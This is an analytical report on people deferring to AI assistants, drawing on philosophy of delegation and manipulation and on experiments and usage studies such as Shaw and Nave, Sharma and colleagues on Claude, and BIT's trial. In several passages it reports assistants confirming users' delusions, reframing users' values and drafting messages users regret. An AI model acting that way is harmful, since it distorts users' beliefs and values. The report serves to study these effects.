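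Now suppose she can see the forecast before deciding. The forecast is 60%, and the bet costs 90p and pays £1 if it rains. The system would reject the bet, because a 60% chance of rain implies an average loss of 30p (0.6 × £1 − 90p). She should accept it, because she knows it will rain and she will make 10p. Delegating was better than ignoring the forecast, but using the forecast as evidence was better still.

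### Who sets the question

The first premise of the argument for deferring is about the best answer, and an answer can only be best for a particular question. If the assistant has an excellent record of judging which of two jobs will leave people better off, the woman has good reason to trust its answer to that question, but the record gives her no reason to think she is asking the right question. She might do better to ask whether she could do the new job from home, or what she wants from the next ten years.

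People normally delegate to AI after somebody has framed the problem, as Yao (2026) notes in *When AI Does the Work, What Is Learning For?*, citing Candrian and Scherer. An institution first turns its purposes into rules, prompts or performance targets, and the system then works within them. Yao imagines an AI that flawlessly carries out any task once someone has specified the goals, and argues that people would still have to decide which purposes should govern and who must answer for the result. This is partly true by definition, because Yao stipulates that the AI has no authority over purposes.

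People usually frame a question before they delegate it. That order is less clear when an assistant changes the question, as when it turned the woman's question about the job into one about money left after rent. Some of the framing then happens after she has handed the problem over, and a record of only the answers would leave that part out.

A defender of deference could reply that framing is a skill and can have a track record too. Some careers advisers are known for asking the question a client has been avoiding. Researchers could test whether an assistant is as good by randomly assigning people facing a big decision to frame it themselves or let an assistant frame it, then asking them a year later how well they had decided by their own standards.

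I think the reply is right in principle, but such a record would be harder to interpret than a record of answers. The framing might change the standards by which users judge their choices. If an assistant keeps asking about money, a user may come to care more about money, and may later be pleased with a choice she would once have regretted. She also can't regret missing an option she never found out about. Researchers could reduce both problems by having people write down at the start what matters to them, and by showing them at the end what they had overlooked.

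The woman can also judge the framing for herself, because the right question can be easy to recognise even when it is hard to work out. If the assistant asks whom she would be leaving behind, she knows at once that this matters, without relying on the assistant's track record.

Most of Herrmann and colleagues' framework treats a decision problem as a given set of options. They find that it is rational for a person to delegate every possible problem to an agent only under very demanding conditions. Even if the agent shares her values, she must totally trust its expectations, meaning that whenever she learns that the agent expects some quantity to be at least a certain amount, she expects at least that much too. Any difference between their values must be very small. The conditions for delegating only one kind of problem are less demanding. The researchers also consider an agent's "reach",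 the actions available to it, which can change the problems that come up.

Suppose that staying is worth 6 to the woman and moving is worth 5, so on her own she stays and gets 6. The assistant would think of asking the new employer about remote work, which is worth 10 to her and has an even chance of success. But it overrates money, so if the employer refuses, it will accept the move. Compare three arrangements:

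she decides alone: 6

she delegates everything: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 5 = 7.5

the assistant finds the options and she chooses: 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6 = 8

The user does better by delegating to the assistant than by deciding alone, even though its values differ from hers. She does better still if the assistant adds options and she makes the choice herself, provided she can tell what each option is worth to her and choosing doesn't take too much time or cause her too much worry.

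### If the tool were never wrong

Now suppose an assistant always found the right question and gave the best answer to it. Some objections to delegating would remain.

The philosophers Nir Eisikovits and Dan Feldman are concerned about what Aristotle called phronesis, or practical wisdom, the ability to see what matters in a particular case and act well on it. Yang (2026), in *Against Moral Deference*, reconstructs their argument, which goes roughly like this:

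1. What is distinctive of human beings is the excellent use of reason, and practical wisdom is a crucial part of it.
2. People develop virtues by using their reason again and again.
3. Having and exercising these virtues is part of living well, and not just a way to get other things.
4. So if AI gradually takes over people's practical decisions, they live less well, even if the decisions improve.

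Someone who doubts that human beings have a distinctive function can reject the first step. That doubt doesn't affect a more modest version of the argument, which is that judgement is a skill that fades without use. Either version is a reason not to hand over many decisions, but only a weak reason not to hand over any single one. Most people consider only a few job offers in their lives, for example, and get far more practice from dealing with colleagues and relatives. The objection is also weaker when somebody else bears the consequences. The practice a judge gets from deciding a case does little for a defendant who is jailed by mistake.

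Yao distinguishes losing a skill from losing control. Doctors can stop calculating risk scores by hand without much harm, as long as they can still notice when a score makes no sense for a patient. Yao calls the more serious loss, that of control, "capacity dissolution". It happens when people can no longer tell what they have delegated, judge whether they should have, or step in. It can go unnoticed because the work keeps looking better.

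Moral questions raise a different difficulty. The philosopher Alison Hills gives the example of Eleanor, who has always enjoyed eating meat but realises that it raises moral issues. Instead of thinking about them, she asks a reliable friend, who tells her that eating meat is wrong, and she believes it. Eleanor may now know that it is wrong, but she doesn't understand why, so she can't explain it or work out whether wearing leather shoes is wrong too. The woman might similarly ask the assistant whether she owes it to her father to stay. If she stays only because the answer was yes, she may do the right thing without understanding why it is right.

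Another philosopher, Paulina Sliwa, has defended relying on others' moral advice. People often ask for it when a question is hard or when they suspect themselves of bias, and that can be the conscientious thing to do. A woman who badly wants the new job has reason to distrust her conclusion that her father will be fine. Hills's point seems to me a good reason to ask for an explanation along with the answer, but a weak reason not to ask at all. Raz's account of authority applies only where deciding correctly matters more than deciding for oneself. Some people would say that deciding for oneself matters at least as much when choosing where to live or whom to marry.

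Other decisions may need a person to answer for them. Susienka, in *Bearing the Moral Weight* (2026), argues this about high-stakes decisions that judges, doctors and citizens make about other people. A defendant facing life in prison deserves to be sentenced by someone who appreciates what the sentence will do to their life, endorses it and bears its moral weight. Susienka calls this "recognition respect", the philosopher Stephen Darwall's term for the respect due to people simply as moral agents. On this view, an AI cannot give that respect, even if it chooses the same sentence a good judge would. A judge who merely reads out the AI's sentence doesn't give it either.

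Susienka doubts that the obvious compromise, having a judge review the AI's sentence and take responsibility for it, would be enough. Judges would be under pressure to approve, and the legal scholar Karen Yeung has warned that people in such positions may become "moral crumple zones", who absorb the blame for systems they only partly control.

Susienka also objects that statistical predictions are about people of a certain kind and not about the individual. But a doctor's prognosis also depends on the outcomes of earlier patients, so this can't be what sets human decisions apart. Preserving recognition may also mean accepting more errors. If an AI made five serious errors in a hundred sentences and judges made ten, insisting on human decisions would give five more people in every hundred a seriously wrong sentence. Some defendants might accept that risk to face a human judge, and others would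 not.

The argument does not directly cover the job offer, because the woman is deciding about her own life. It applies more closely when she has to tell her father she is leaving. He might accept better work or a need for money as a reason. "The assistant recommended it" would be a poor answer even if the recommendation was right, because he is asking for her reasons.

### Does responsibility keep people thinking?

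Yang, writing in Boston College's undergraduate philosophy journal, uses the point about responsibility to defend AI advice. The argument is about artificial moral agents, hypothetical systems that would choose their own ethical standards and act on them without human supervision. Yang argues that without conscious feelings such a system could not understand why anything matters morally, so it could not be responsible for what it did. Punishing it would be like kicking a rock that had rolled downhill and hurt someone. The people who used it would remain responsible, which would give them a strong reason to stay involved.

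Yang thinks such a system could even strengthen practical wisdom if it were used as an adviser. A hospital committee deciding who gets an organ could leave the medical records and survival estimates to the AI, and spend its time on how to weigh length of life against quality of life. When the two disagreed, the members would have to examine the AI's reasoning, and would learn something whichever was right.

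Yang also has an argument from compound error. If a system is right 95% of the time at each step of a moral problem, then over five steps it is right throughout only

0.95^5 ≈ 77%

of the time, and over ten steps about 60%. This assumes that the errors are independent and that no later step corrects an earlier one. More importantly, the same arithmetic applies to people. Someone who is right 90% of the time at each step gets through five steps without a mistake only 59% of the time. So the calculation favours human control only if people are more accurate at each step or can catch the system's errors.

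The weakest part of Yang's case is the claim that responsibility keeps people engaged. It can also lead them to defer, as it does the judge in McLaughlin and Spiess's model, who follows the tool for fear of blame. People who must answer for a decision can protect themselves by thinking hard about it or by doing what the tool recommended. Which they choose probably depends on how others would treat them after a mistake. A hospital that asks its doctors to explain every departure from the AI's advice, but never asks them to explain following it, gives them a reason to follow it without thinking.

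The woman with the job offer has no employer or court to satisfy, but she will have to live with the result. That may make her think carefully, or worry about getting it wrong may make her more eager to let something else decide. Philosophy can't settle which is more likely. Experiments on cognitive surrender are a better guide. Shaw and Nave use that term for adopting an AI's output with minimal scrutiny instead of reasoning for oneself.

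## What happens when people hand judgement over

Shaw and Nave (2026), in *Thinking—Fast, Slow, and Artificial*, gave people puzzles that have a tempting wrong answer. In a well-known puzzle of this kind, a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together, and the bat costs $1 more than the ball. Many people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but then the bat would cost $1.10 and the pair $1.20. The correct answer is 5 cents.

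In three preregistered experiments, 1,372 people made 9,593 attempts at such puzzles, usually with a GPT-4o chatbot on screen that they could consult or ignore. A hidden instruction made the chatbot give the correct answer to some puzzles and the tempting wrong answer to others, at random. It sounded confident and gave a short explanation either way.

In the first experiment, 121 people had no chatbot and 238 had one.

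| | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| No chatbot | 45.8% |
| Chatbot available and right | 71.0% |
| Chatbot available and wrong | 31.5% |

People who had the chatbot consulted it on just over half of the puzzles. When they did, they gave its answer 93% of the time if it was right and 80% if it was wrong. Their confidence averaged 77%, compared with 65% among people who had no chatbot, and did not clearly fall when the chatbot gave more wrong answers. In the third experiment, which measured confidence on each puzzle, people were about as confident when the chatbot was wrong as when it was right.

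The figure of 80% overstates how often the chatbot led people astray, because many of them would have fallen for the tempting answer anyway. We can estimate the difference it made. A wrong chatbot lowered accuracy by 14.3 points over all the puzzles, but people consulted it on only 52.8% of them. If it had no effect when they ignored it, the drop on the puzzles where they consulted it was

14.3 / 0.528 ≈ 27 percentage points

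Out of 100 puzzles on which people consulted a chatbot that gave a wrong answer, they gave the same answer on about 80. They got about 27 fewer right than they would have alone, and they would probably have got most of the other 53 of the 80 wrong anyway. Shaw and Nave count all 80 as cognitive surrender, but some of these people may have worked through the puzzle, made the usual mistake and then found that the chatbot agreed with them. The experiment recorded people's answers but not their reasoning, so Shaw and Nave can't tell them from people who copied without thinking.

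### Time pressure, pay and feedback

In the second experiment, some of the 485 participants had only 30 seconds per puzzle. Without the chatbot, the time limit lowered accuracy from 46.9% to 32.6%. Under the limit, people who consulted the chatbot at least twice got 71.3% of puzzles right when the chatbot was right and 12.1% when it was wrong. Without the limit, the figures were 80.0% and 20.4%. Correct help therefore more than made up for the lost time. But people under the limit did not consult the chatbot more often, using it on 50% of puzzles compared with 54% for people without the limit.

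In the third experiment, some of the 450 participants earned 20 cents and a chance in a $20 lottery for each correct answer, and learned straight after each puzzle whether they had got it right. They rejected 42.3% of the chatbot's wrong answers, compared with 20.0% among participants who had neither pay nor feedback. They also accepted slightly more of its correct answers. Shaw and Nave conclude that pay and feedback reduce surrender but do not eliminate it.

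| | No chatbot | Chatbot right | Chatbot wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| No pay or feedback | 42.4% | 68.5% | 30.7% |
| Pay and feedback | 64.2% | 81.0% | 45.5% |

But the table gives no sign that a wrong answer from the chatbot did less damage to people who had a reason to check it. Wrong answers lowered accuracy by 11.7 points among people without pay or feedback and by 18.7 points among people who had both. Pay and feedback made people better at the puzzles in general, so they had more correct answers to lose. Chance could also explain the difference between the two drops, because each person solved only one puzzle without the chatbot. The experiment can't separate the effect of the money from that of the feedback, which would have shown people that the chatbot was often wrong.

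### When the tool is usually right

Current assistants rarely get puzzles like these wrong, so the experiments exposed people to far more errors than they would normally meet. If people consulted and followed a more reliable chatbot in the same way, we could estimate their accuracy from the first experiment. For a chatbot that is right with probability p, it would be

p × 71.0% + (1 − p) × 31.5%

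With p = 0.5, accuracy with the chatbot comes to 51.3%, above the 45.8% that people managed alone. With p = 0.95, it is 69.0%. People would do worse with the chatbot than without it only if it were wrong nearly two-thirds of the time. But that threshold depends on how well they do alone. Among people with pay and feedback, average accuracy was about the same with the chatbot (63.3%) as without it.

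Shaw and Nave write that "cognitive surrender is not inherently irrational", since deferring to a system with a better record can be the best policy. Participants who had found chatbots reliable outside the lab had some reason to accept the answers they got. The experiments show that people often miss errors, but not that they trust their usual assistants too much.

Like the assistant in the example of the 100 decisions, a tool that is right 95% of the time may still do badly on questions that depend on something only the user knows. A user who has seen it succeed on ordinary questions may have stopped checking its answers by the time she asks an unusual one. People miss many errors in the bat-and-ball puzzle even though an answer takes only a few seconds to check, and the woman with the job offer can't use arithmetic to find a mistake about what matters to her.

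People who said they trusted AI were more likely to accept its wrong answers, while those who enjoy effortful thinking, or who scored higher on a short intelligence test, were less likely to. These are correlations, so they don't show that making someone less trusting would make her more accurate. Someone who distrusted the chatbot would also benefit less when it was right.

### What people hand over to Claude

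Outside the laboratory, people choose for themselves what to delegate. Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for signs of this in 1.5 million conversations with Claude from one week in December 2025. They were interested in what they call disempowerment, which occurs when an assistant makes someone's beliefs less accurate, her value judgements less her own, or her actions less in line with her values. A language model read the conversations and rated the potential for each of these as none, mild, moderate or severe. Anthropic reports these approximate rates:

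| What could be distorted | Example of a severe case | Moderate | Severe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Beliefs about reality | Claude confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 1 in 245 | 1 in 1,300 |
| Value judgements | A user says she trusts only Claude's ethical guidance | 1 in 210 | 1 in 2,100 |
| Actions | A user hands over many decisions in different parts of life | 1 in 113 | 1 in 6,000 |

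These rates measure the potential for harm, not actual harm. Sharma and colleagues compare this potential to a doctor's power over a patient. A doctor controls both the treatment and much of what the patient knows about it, and could do great damage, but whether that happens depends on how the doctor behaves. For example, the category for value judgements covers users who delegate moral judgements to Claude. Someone who regularly asks whether she has treated her sister fairly could fall into it even if every answer is wise.

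That makes the category more useful for this report, since it comes close to counting delegation itself. The category for actions also comes close, and it is the most common of the three at the moderate level. Typically, a user asks for the exact words to send to a partner or relative and accepts them with little or no change. The rates also vary widely by topic. About 8% of conversations about relationships and lifestyle had moderate or severe potential of some kind, compared with under 1% of those about software.

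In an example from Anthropic, someone is deciding whether to quit her job. After talking to Claude, she begins to give more weight to pay and job titles than to the creative work she actually cares about. A transcript of the conversation would seldom reveal this shift.

They did find some signs of actual harm. In about 1 conversation in 2,100, users appeared to have adopted a false belief and acted on it, for example by ending a relationship. In about 1 in 5,600, they had done something that seemed out of line with their values. Some had sent a message Claude drafted, then come back to say things like "it wasn't me". The researchers found no clear case of a user adopting a distorted value judgement. They regard these figures as minimums, because people who regret following advice may never return to say so.

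Because the rates are low, even rare rating errors could also distort them. The model's ratings were within one level of a human's in over 95% of test cases, but that measure counts it as agreement when the model rates a "moderate" conversation "severe". If the model wrongly rated one conversation in 2,600 as severe, those errors would account for half of the 1 in 1,300 with severe potential for false beliefs. The figures are best read as rough orders of magnitude, and they cover only one company's assistant.

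### Ratings and trends

To see whether users mind, Sharma and colleagues examined more than 500,000 conversations that users had rated thumbs up or thumbs down. Conversations with moderate or severe disempowerment potential got a larger share of thumbs up than average. The share was below average when a user seemed to have acted against her values, but the method partly explains this, because the researchers often identified such cases by the user's regret. Users who seemed to have acted on false beliefs still gave a thumbs up more often than average, presumably because they didn't know the beliefs were false.

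This matters for training because developers use people's preferences to teach models which replies are better. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that predicts which reply people would prefer, on 360 invented conversations designed to lead Claude to take over the user's judgement. Using it to pick the best of up to 32 replies did not clearly raise or lower the share that took over the user's judgement. Training with this kind of model would therefore neither encourage the behaviour nor remove it.

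In the rated conversations, moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, with a sharp rise around June 2025, though it stayed below 10%. The cause is unclear. The rise also appeared within the riskiest topics, so a shift towards personal topics can't explain all of it. It began around the time Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 4 and Opus 4, but it continued gradually for months. People may have grown more comfortable confiding in Claude. The trend could also appear without any change in how people use Claude. As the models made fewer basic mistakes, users may have sent fewer complaints about them, which would leave personal conversations as a larger share of the rated ones.

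### Learning a tool's bias

A person may also carry an AI's influence into judgements she makes alone. In *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements* (2024), Glickman and Sharot showed people sets of 12 faces for half a second each and asked whether each set looked more sad or more happy on average. Half of the sets were sadder and half were happier. A first group of 50 people called 53% of the sets sad. The researchers trained an AI system on these answers, and it exaggerated the slight bias, classifying 65% of new sets as sad.

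Another 50 people then judged 300 sets each. For every set, they gave their own answer, saw the AI's, and could change theirs. Working alone beforehand, they had called 49.9% of the sets sad. By the last block of trials with the AI, they called 61.4% sad in their first answers, before seeing the AI's. People who saw other participants' answers instead of the AI's showed no clear change.

The AI was more biased and more consistent than people, which made its bias easier to learn. People also gave its answers more weight because they knew an AI had produced them. When the researchers passed the same answers off as another person's, the share of sad answers in the last block was only 55.3%.

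The same process can improve judgement. In a second task, 120 people estimated what percentage of a cloud of dots was moving to the right. Practice with an accurate algorithm reduced the average error in their own estimates from 15.0 to 13.5 percentage points. An algorithm that overstated the figure by about 25 points shifted their estimates upwards by only about 2. Relative to how much people's answers varied, the two algorithms had about equally strong effects, but people believed the accurate one had influenced them more. They seem to have underestimated the biased algorithm's influence because they could tell it was less reliable.

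Glickman and Sharot didn't test how long these changes last, so the changes may fade soon after the session. They suggest testing whether greater awareness of AI bias would help, though warnings did not protect people from the biased autocomplete described earlier. Judging faces is also very different from choosing a career, and nobody has shown that an assistant that always begins with salary teaches its users to do the same.

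### Less time on mathematics, and less learning

A larger body of evidence concerns students, who can hand over the exercises meant to build a skill. *Faster Completion, Less Learning* (Rismanchian, Uzun and colleagues, 2026) used ten years of records from ALEKS, an online mathematics platform. It compared word problems, which a student can paste into a chatbot, with problems that require reading and adjusting a graph on screen, which were much harder to hand over. If students were getting faster for some general reason, they should have spent less time on both kinds.

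The time students spent on problems fell only for word problems. In the eleven quarters after ChatGPT's release in late 2022, it fell relative to graph problems by 26.9% among college students, 31.3% among high school students and 9.0% among middle school students, with no detectable change among ten- and eleven-year-olds. In placement tests, which decide a student's first college mathematics course, students also sped up on word problems, but only when unsupervised.

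The researchers then looked at 6,698 answers to questions that the platform had assigned at random in supervised tests. The odds of a correct answer to a word problem fell by 25% relative to graph problems over the same eleven quarters. Odds are the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong, so if 60% of students would otherwise have answered correctly, a fall of 25% would leave about 53%. The true fall could plausibly be anywhere from 2% to 44%. In unsupervised tests, the odds rose by 85%.

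Rismanchian and colleagues argue that only AI use would make test scores fall under supervision and rise without it. But the two changes could have separate causes. Chatbot use during unsupervised tests would explain the rise, and a general decline in reading could explain the lower scores on supervised word problems. The researchers also never observed anyone using AI, and the records of study time and test results come from different groups of students.

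Randomised experiments make their explanation more plausible. Rismanchian and colleagues describe a trial by Bastani and colleagues in which about 1,000 high-school students practised mathematics with or without GPT-4. The students with GPT-4 did 48% better than the others during practice but 17% worse in a later exam without it. In experiments by Liu and colleagues, people who had used AI gave up sooner on later tasks they had to do alone.

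Rules determine the answers to word problems, so solving them is not judgement in the sense used here. The findings are still relevant to judgement because they concern people's ability to check an assistant's work. A student who never learns to set up an equation will find it harder to notice when a chatbot has set one up wrongly. These studies don't show whether people also get worse at deciding what matters when an assistant often does it for them.

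### When reasons crowd out what the user knows

Chen, Gao and Liang (2025), in *Revealing AI Reasoning Increases Trust but Crowds Out Unique Human Knowledge*, tested whether an AI's explanations help people avoid following it blindly. In their experiment, 752 people decided which job applicants to hire. In the first 20 rounds, both the participants and the AI had ratings of each applicant's education and experience. In the next 20, participants also saw a rating of how well the applicant's personality suited the job, which mattered more than either of the other ratings. The researchers told them that the AI didn't have this rating.

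Participants made a decision, saw the AI's recommendation and then made a final decision. Some saw only the recommendation, while others also saw a short or long version of the AI's reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Agreed with the AI when they knew more than it did | Gain in accuracy from the extra rating |
|---|---|---|
| None | 77.3% | 18.2 points |
| Brief | 81.3% | 16.2 points |
| Long | 81.7% | 15.0 points |

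People who saw the reasoning agreed with the AI more often and gained less from information only they had. The extra rating still helped them a good deal, so "crowds out" is a strong term for a loss of two or three points. The loss may also be smaller than it looks, because showing the reasoning had already helped people slightly in the first 20 rounds, when the AI had as much information as they did. That left them less room to improve afterwards.

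Even so, the result raises a problem for the advice to ask for reasons. The AI's reasoning covered education and experience, perhaps sensibly, but it couldn't help a participant decide how much weight to give a rating the AI had never seen. If the woman asks why she should take the job, she may get a careful account of pay and prospects, but she won't learn anything about her father from it. She would learn more by asking what information would change the assistant's recommendation.

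### Designs meant to keep people reasoning

Several groups of researchers have tried to build assistants that help people without replacing their reasoning. *How does LLM use affect decision-making?* (2025) reports a trial of one such assistant by the Behavioural Insights Team (BIT), a research company that began as a unit of the British government. BIT randomly assigned British and American adults to four groups and analysed the answers of 3,793. One group had no AI. A second could click to consult an assistant running on Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. A third had to send the assistant at least one message before answering each question. The fourth had to do the same, but with a "reflective" assistant instructed to ask questions, such as what felt most important about the problem, instead of giving answers.

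The questions tested well-known biases. In one, people had already paid for a hotel meeting room when a better room became available for free. The money was gone either way, so it should not have affected their choice, but more people stuck with the hotel when they had paid $300 than when they had paid $30. The table gives this gap and three others in percentage points. Some of the figures were calculated from BIT's regression results.

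| What changed people's choices | No AI | Advice | Reflective questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Having paid more for the worse room | 29 | 16 | 24 |
| Bad luck on the more reliable of two routes | 32 | 10 | 25 |
| Adding an inferior magazine subscription to the list | 10 | 30 | 17 |
| Killing one person to save five by pushing him, not by switching a train's track | 71 | 67 | 56 |

Plain advice reduced the first two biases and also anchoring, in which an irrelevant number influences an estimate. Seeing 50,000 instead of 100 raised the typical estimate of daily births in the United States by about 24,000 among people without AI and about 2,000 among people who got advice. But advice made the magazine bias worse. When the list contained the inferior subscription, the assistant correctly said that this option was there to make the expensive one look good, and then recommended the expensive one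 as the most logical choice.

People who used the reflective assistant differed reliably from those without AI only on the train question. Their answers about pushing the man and switching the track were closer together. That may be more consistent, but it isn't clearly better, because a person can have good reasons to think that pushing someone to his death is worse. On the other questions, the assistant's prompts may have been too general. Danry and colleagues did help people spot bad logic, using questions that each pointed to a particular flaw.

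The median participant took about 6 minutes without AI and nearly 10 with either compulsory assistant. Of the people who started, 94% finished without AI, 83% with the optional assistant, 70% with compulsory advice and 65% with compulsory reflective questions. Most of the dropout therefore seems to come from making people chat at all, and only a little from withholding the answer. The dropout also weakens the results, since the people who stayed may differ from those who left. BIT calculates that, in the worst case, some of the effects could disappear or reverse.

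At the end, everyone faced two new problems without AI, one about money already spent and one about an inferior option. The four groups did not differ reliably. People who had received good advice about the meeting room had apparently taken the answer without learning the principle, and the reflective questions hadn't taught it either.

### Explaining the difference

An explanation may teach more if it addresses the mistake a person is likely to make. Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues (2025), in *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills*, tested this with 628 people who had to recommend exercises. Suppose an AI recommends swimming for someone with a bad knee. An ordinary explanation lists everything in favour of swimming. To give a contrastive explanation, the AI predicts that most people would recommend running, and explains only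 that swimming is better than running because it spares the knee.

The researchers compared five conditions: no AI, ordinary explanations, and three kinds of contrastive explanation. One contrasted the AI's choice with the answer a separate model predicted people would give, one with a random alternative, and one with the answer the participant had just given. People who saw the contrast with a predicted answer became better at choosing exercises on their own than people who saw ordinary explanations, and their decisions with the AI's help were no less accurate. People who saw the contrast with a random alternative seemed to learn less, though the evidence for this difference was weak.

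Asking people to commit to an answer first is a common suggestion for preventing overreliance, but people tend to dislike it. In the experiment, doing so brought no reliable gain in learning or accuracy over predicting their answer, and it made them feel less competent and less independent. Predicting the answer spares users this discomfort, but someone has to collect enough human answers to build a model of what people get wrong. The experiment measured learning only over a short period.

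The method also assumes that the AI has the better answer and that the person should learn why. That assumption is more reasonable for choosing exercises for a bad knee than for choosing where to live. If an assistant predicted that the woman would stay for her father's sake and explained why higher pay should matter more, it would be teaching her its own values.

Another approach is to give people information to reason with and leave the conclusion to them. Some of the eight kinds of "reasoning cue" in the sepsis study by Sivaraman and colleagues did this, such as notes on what was unusual about a patient. But the study included 25 intensive-care physicians, too few to establish how much each kind of cue improves treatment or whether the improvement would justify the extra reading in a busy ward.

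Developers who want people to reason for themselves also need them to continue using the assistant. People gave Claude higher ratings for conversations in which they were handing over their judgement, and more participants dropped out of BIT's survey when they had to talk to an assistant that wouldn't give them an answer. In daily life, people can switch to an assistant that answers straight away, so a design that improves reasoning in an experiment may do little good outside it. A contrastive explanation has an advantage because it still gives people the answer they came for.

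## When shaping a decision is acceptable

Even assistants designed to make people think steer them, because someone has decided which questions the assistants ask and which mistakes they point out. If steering were always wrong, no assistant would be acceptable.

### Can anyone avoid influencing a choice?

Sunstein and Thaler (2003), in *Libertarian Paternalism Is Not An Oxymoron*, describe the director of a cafeteria who notices that customers take more of whatever comes early in the line. She could arrange the food to make customers best off, at random, to make them as fat as possible, or to match what they would choose on their own. The last option sounds the most respectful, but she can't follow it if what they would choose depends on where she puts things. The argument runs roughly like this:

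1. Anyone who offers people options has to present them in some way.
2. The presentation affects what people choose.
3. So whoever presents the options can't avoid influencing the choice.
4. An influence that nobody can avoid should serve the choosers' interests, as they themselves would judge them.
5. So the presenter should pick the presentation that serves those interests best, and leave people free to choose something else.

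Sunstein and Thaler call this libertarian paternalism. They judge people's choices by what those same people would choose with complete information, unlimited ability to think and no lack of willpower, and they consider a choice bad if it differs from that.

The first premise holds for any assistant that replies. The second depends on the case. Researchers still dispute the average size of nudges' effects, but some are large. In New Jersey, the standard car insurance policy was cheap and gave drivers no right to sue, and about 20% paid extra for that right. In Pennsylvania, the standard policy included the right at a higher price, and 75% kept it. Sunstein and Thaler see no reason to think that drivers in the two states want different things.

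The fourth step, the moral one, doesn't follow from the first three. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Ethics of Manipulation* (2018) illustrates the danger with Jones, who is on his way to a job interview in a crowded subway car. He can't help bumping into people, so he takes the chance to bump a rival candidate out of the door as it closes. He can't excuse this by saying that some bumping was inevitable.

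Sunstein and Thaler can reply that Jones fails their fourth step, because he wasn't serving his rival's interests. A passenger who has to lean on somebody does nothing wrong by deliberately leaning on an adult instead of a child. The Jones example refutes the view that an influence is acceptable merely because some influence is unavoidable.

Some influence on a decision is unavoidable, but that doesn't mean all of it is. A surgeon has to mention either survival or death first, but can then mention the other, and giving both tends to shrink the framing effect. Similarly, an assistant listing meals has to put one first, but it doesn't have to call that meal the smart choice.

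Some critics would avoid the problem by requiring people to choose for themselves. Sunstein and Thaler answer that many people would rather not choose, so forcing them to is paternalistic too. Requiring a choice also affects what people choose. When employees had to decide about a pension plan, more joined than under an opt-in rule, but fewer than under automatic enrolment. An assistant that asked how to order every list would soon annoy its users, but it could ask once and remember the answer, which is an easier compromise than employers usually have.

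### Interests that the frame helps to form

Sunstein and Thaler accept that people often have no settled preference until somebody presents them with a choice. This supports their second premise but is a problem for the fourth. Suppose an employee would be glad to be saving if her firm enrolled her in its pension plan, and glad of the extra cash if it didn't. Each default then serves her interests as she would later judge them, so the firm can't use her judgement to choose between them.

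One reply is that frames can move people only so far. No default would make most employees happy to save 99% of their income. Some choices also have an answer hardly anyone would dispute. The University of Chicago once had to decide whether staff would, by default, pay for parking from pre-tax or after-tax income. Pre-tax payment was cheaper for staff, so the university could choose it without knowing anything else about them.

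Researchers can sometimes check whether people have chosen well by their own standards. Sunstein and Thaler describe a study by Benartzi and Thaler in which employees saw the likely retirement incomes from three unlabelled portfolios. One was the employee's own, and the others matched the average and the median choices of colleagues. Only 20% preferred their own portfolio to the median one, so somebody else could apparently have chosen a portfolio that most of them would have liked better.

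These replies work well for parking and fairly well for pensions. They help little with the woman's job offer, because nobody can chart the two lives she is choosing between. If an assistant can't tell whether she would care more about the money or about her father, the argument doesn't justify picking a frame for her. The assistant would do better to ask her, or to present the choice both ways.

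### Influence that goes unnoticed

*Libertarian Paternalism* (2016) quotes Thaler and Sunstein's definition of a nudge, which requires that people can avoid it easily and cheaply. A customer can easily walk past the salad, but she has no reason to try if she doesn't realise that its position is affecting her. Her freedom to choose something else is worth less if she never thinks of using it.

In *Nudge*, Thaler and Sunstein respond with the philosopher John Rawls's principle that a government shouldn't adopt a policy it couldn't defend in public. The cafeteria director could put up a sign explaining that the fruit comes first because most customers say they want to eat more of it. The principle requires only that she could put up the sign without embarrassment, not that she actually do it. A customer who never sees a sign is no better able to resist, but the principle gives her some protection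 against motives the director would want to hide.

### Four accounts of manipulation

People usually call an influence manipulative when they think it is wrong, but philosophers disagree about what the word means. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes several accounts and gives counterexamples to each.

On one account, manipulation means bypassing a person's reasoning, as subliminal advertising would if it worked as well as people imagine. Taken strictly, this excludes guilt trips, since the target still deliberates. Under a looser version that covers any non-rational influence, dressing up for an interview would be manipulative.

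Joel Rudinow held that manipulators either deceive people or play on some supposed weakness. His account covers guilt trips and flattery, but it doesn't explain what deceiving someone and playing on a weakness have in common, or what counts as a weakness.

**Hidden influence.** Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum define manipulation as influencing people in a way they aren't aware of and couldn't easily become aware of. This definition fits framing effects well, but it doesn't cover open manipulation, such as a teenager nagging for a new phone.

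Robert Goodin asked whether an influence is deceptive and whether it goes against the "putative will" of the people subject to it, meaning what we can presume they want. We can simplify this by dropping the question about deception and asking only whether those people would object if they learned how the influence worked.

Three assistants show how the accounts differ. The first lists healthy meals first because its developer thinks most users want to eat better. The second lists meals from paying advertisers first and doesn't label them. The third asks everyone with a job offer about salary first, because its training left it with that habit.

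| Account | Healthy meals first | Advertisers first | Salary first from habit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bypasses reason (strict version) | No, users still compare the meals | No, for the same reason | No, she still thinks about her answer |
| Exploits a weakness | Yes, if the developer relies on people picking early items | Yes | No, nobody is trying to exploit one |
| Hidden influence | Yes, unless the assistant explains the order | Yes | Yes, if she couldn't easily notice it |
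| User would reject it on learning of it | Mostly no | Mostly yes | Depends on the user |

The healthy list and the advertisers' list both work by putting some meals at the top, so technique alone can't distinguish them. The rejection test can, because it depends on whose purposes the order serves. It also allows for exceptions. Someone recovering from an eating disorder might object strongly to a list that starts with the lightest salads, and an assistant that knew about the illness should order the list differently.

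The rejection test works less well as a definition of manipulation. A man whose sister guilt-trips him into seeing a doctor may thank her afterwards, though most people would still say she manipulated him. Another man may resent learning that a friend's honest argument changed his mind. Goodin's full test also requires deception, so it excludes the honest argument but still covers the advertisers' list if users take it for a ranking by quality. "Would she object if she knew?" is still the most useful of the four questions for judging what is acceptable, and a developer can put it to actual users.

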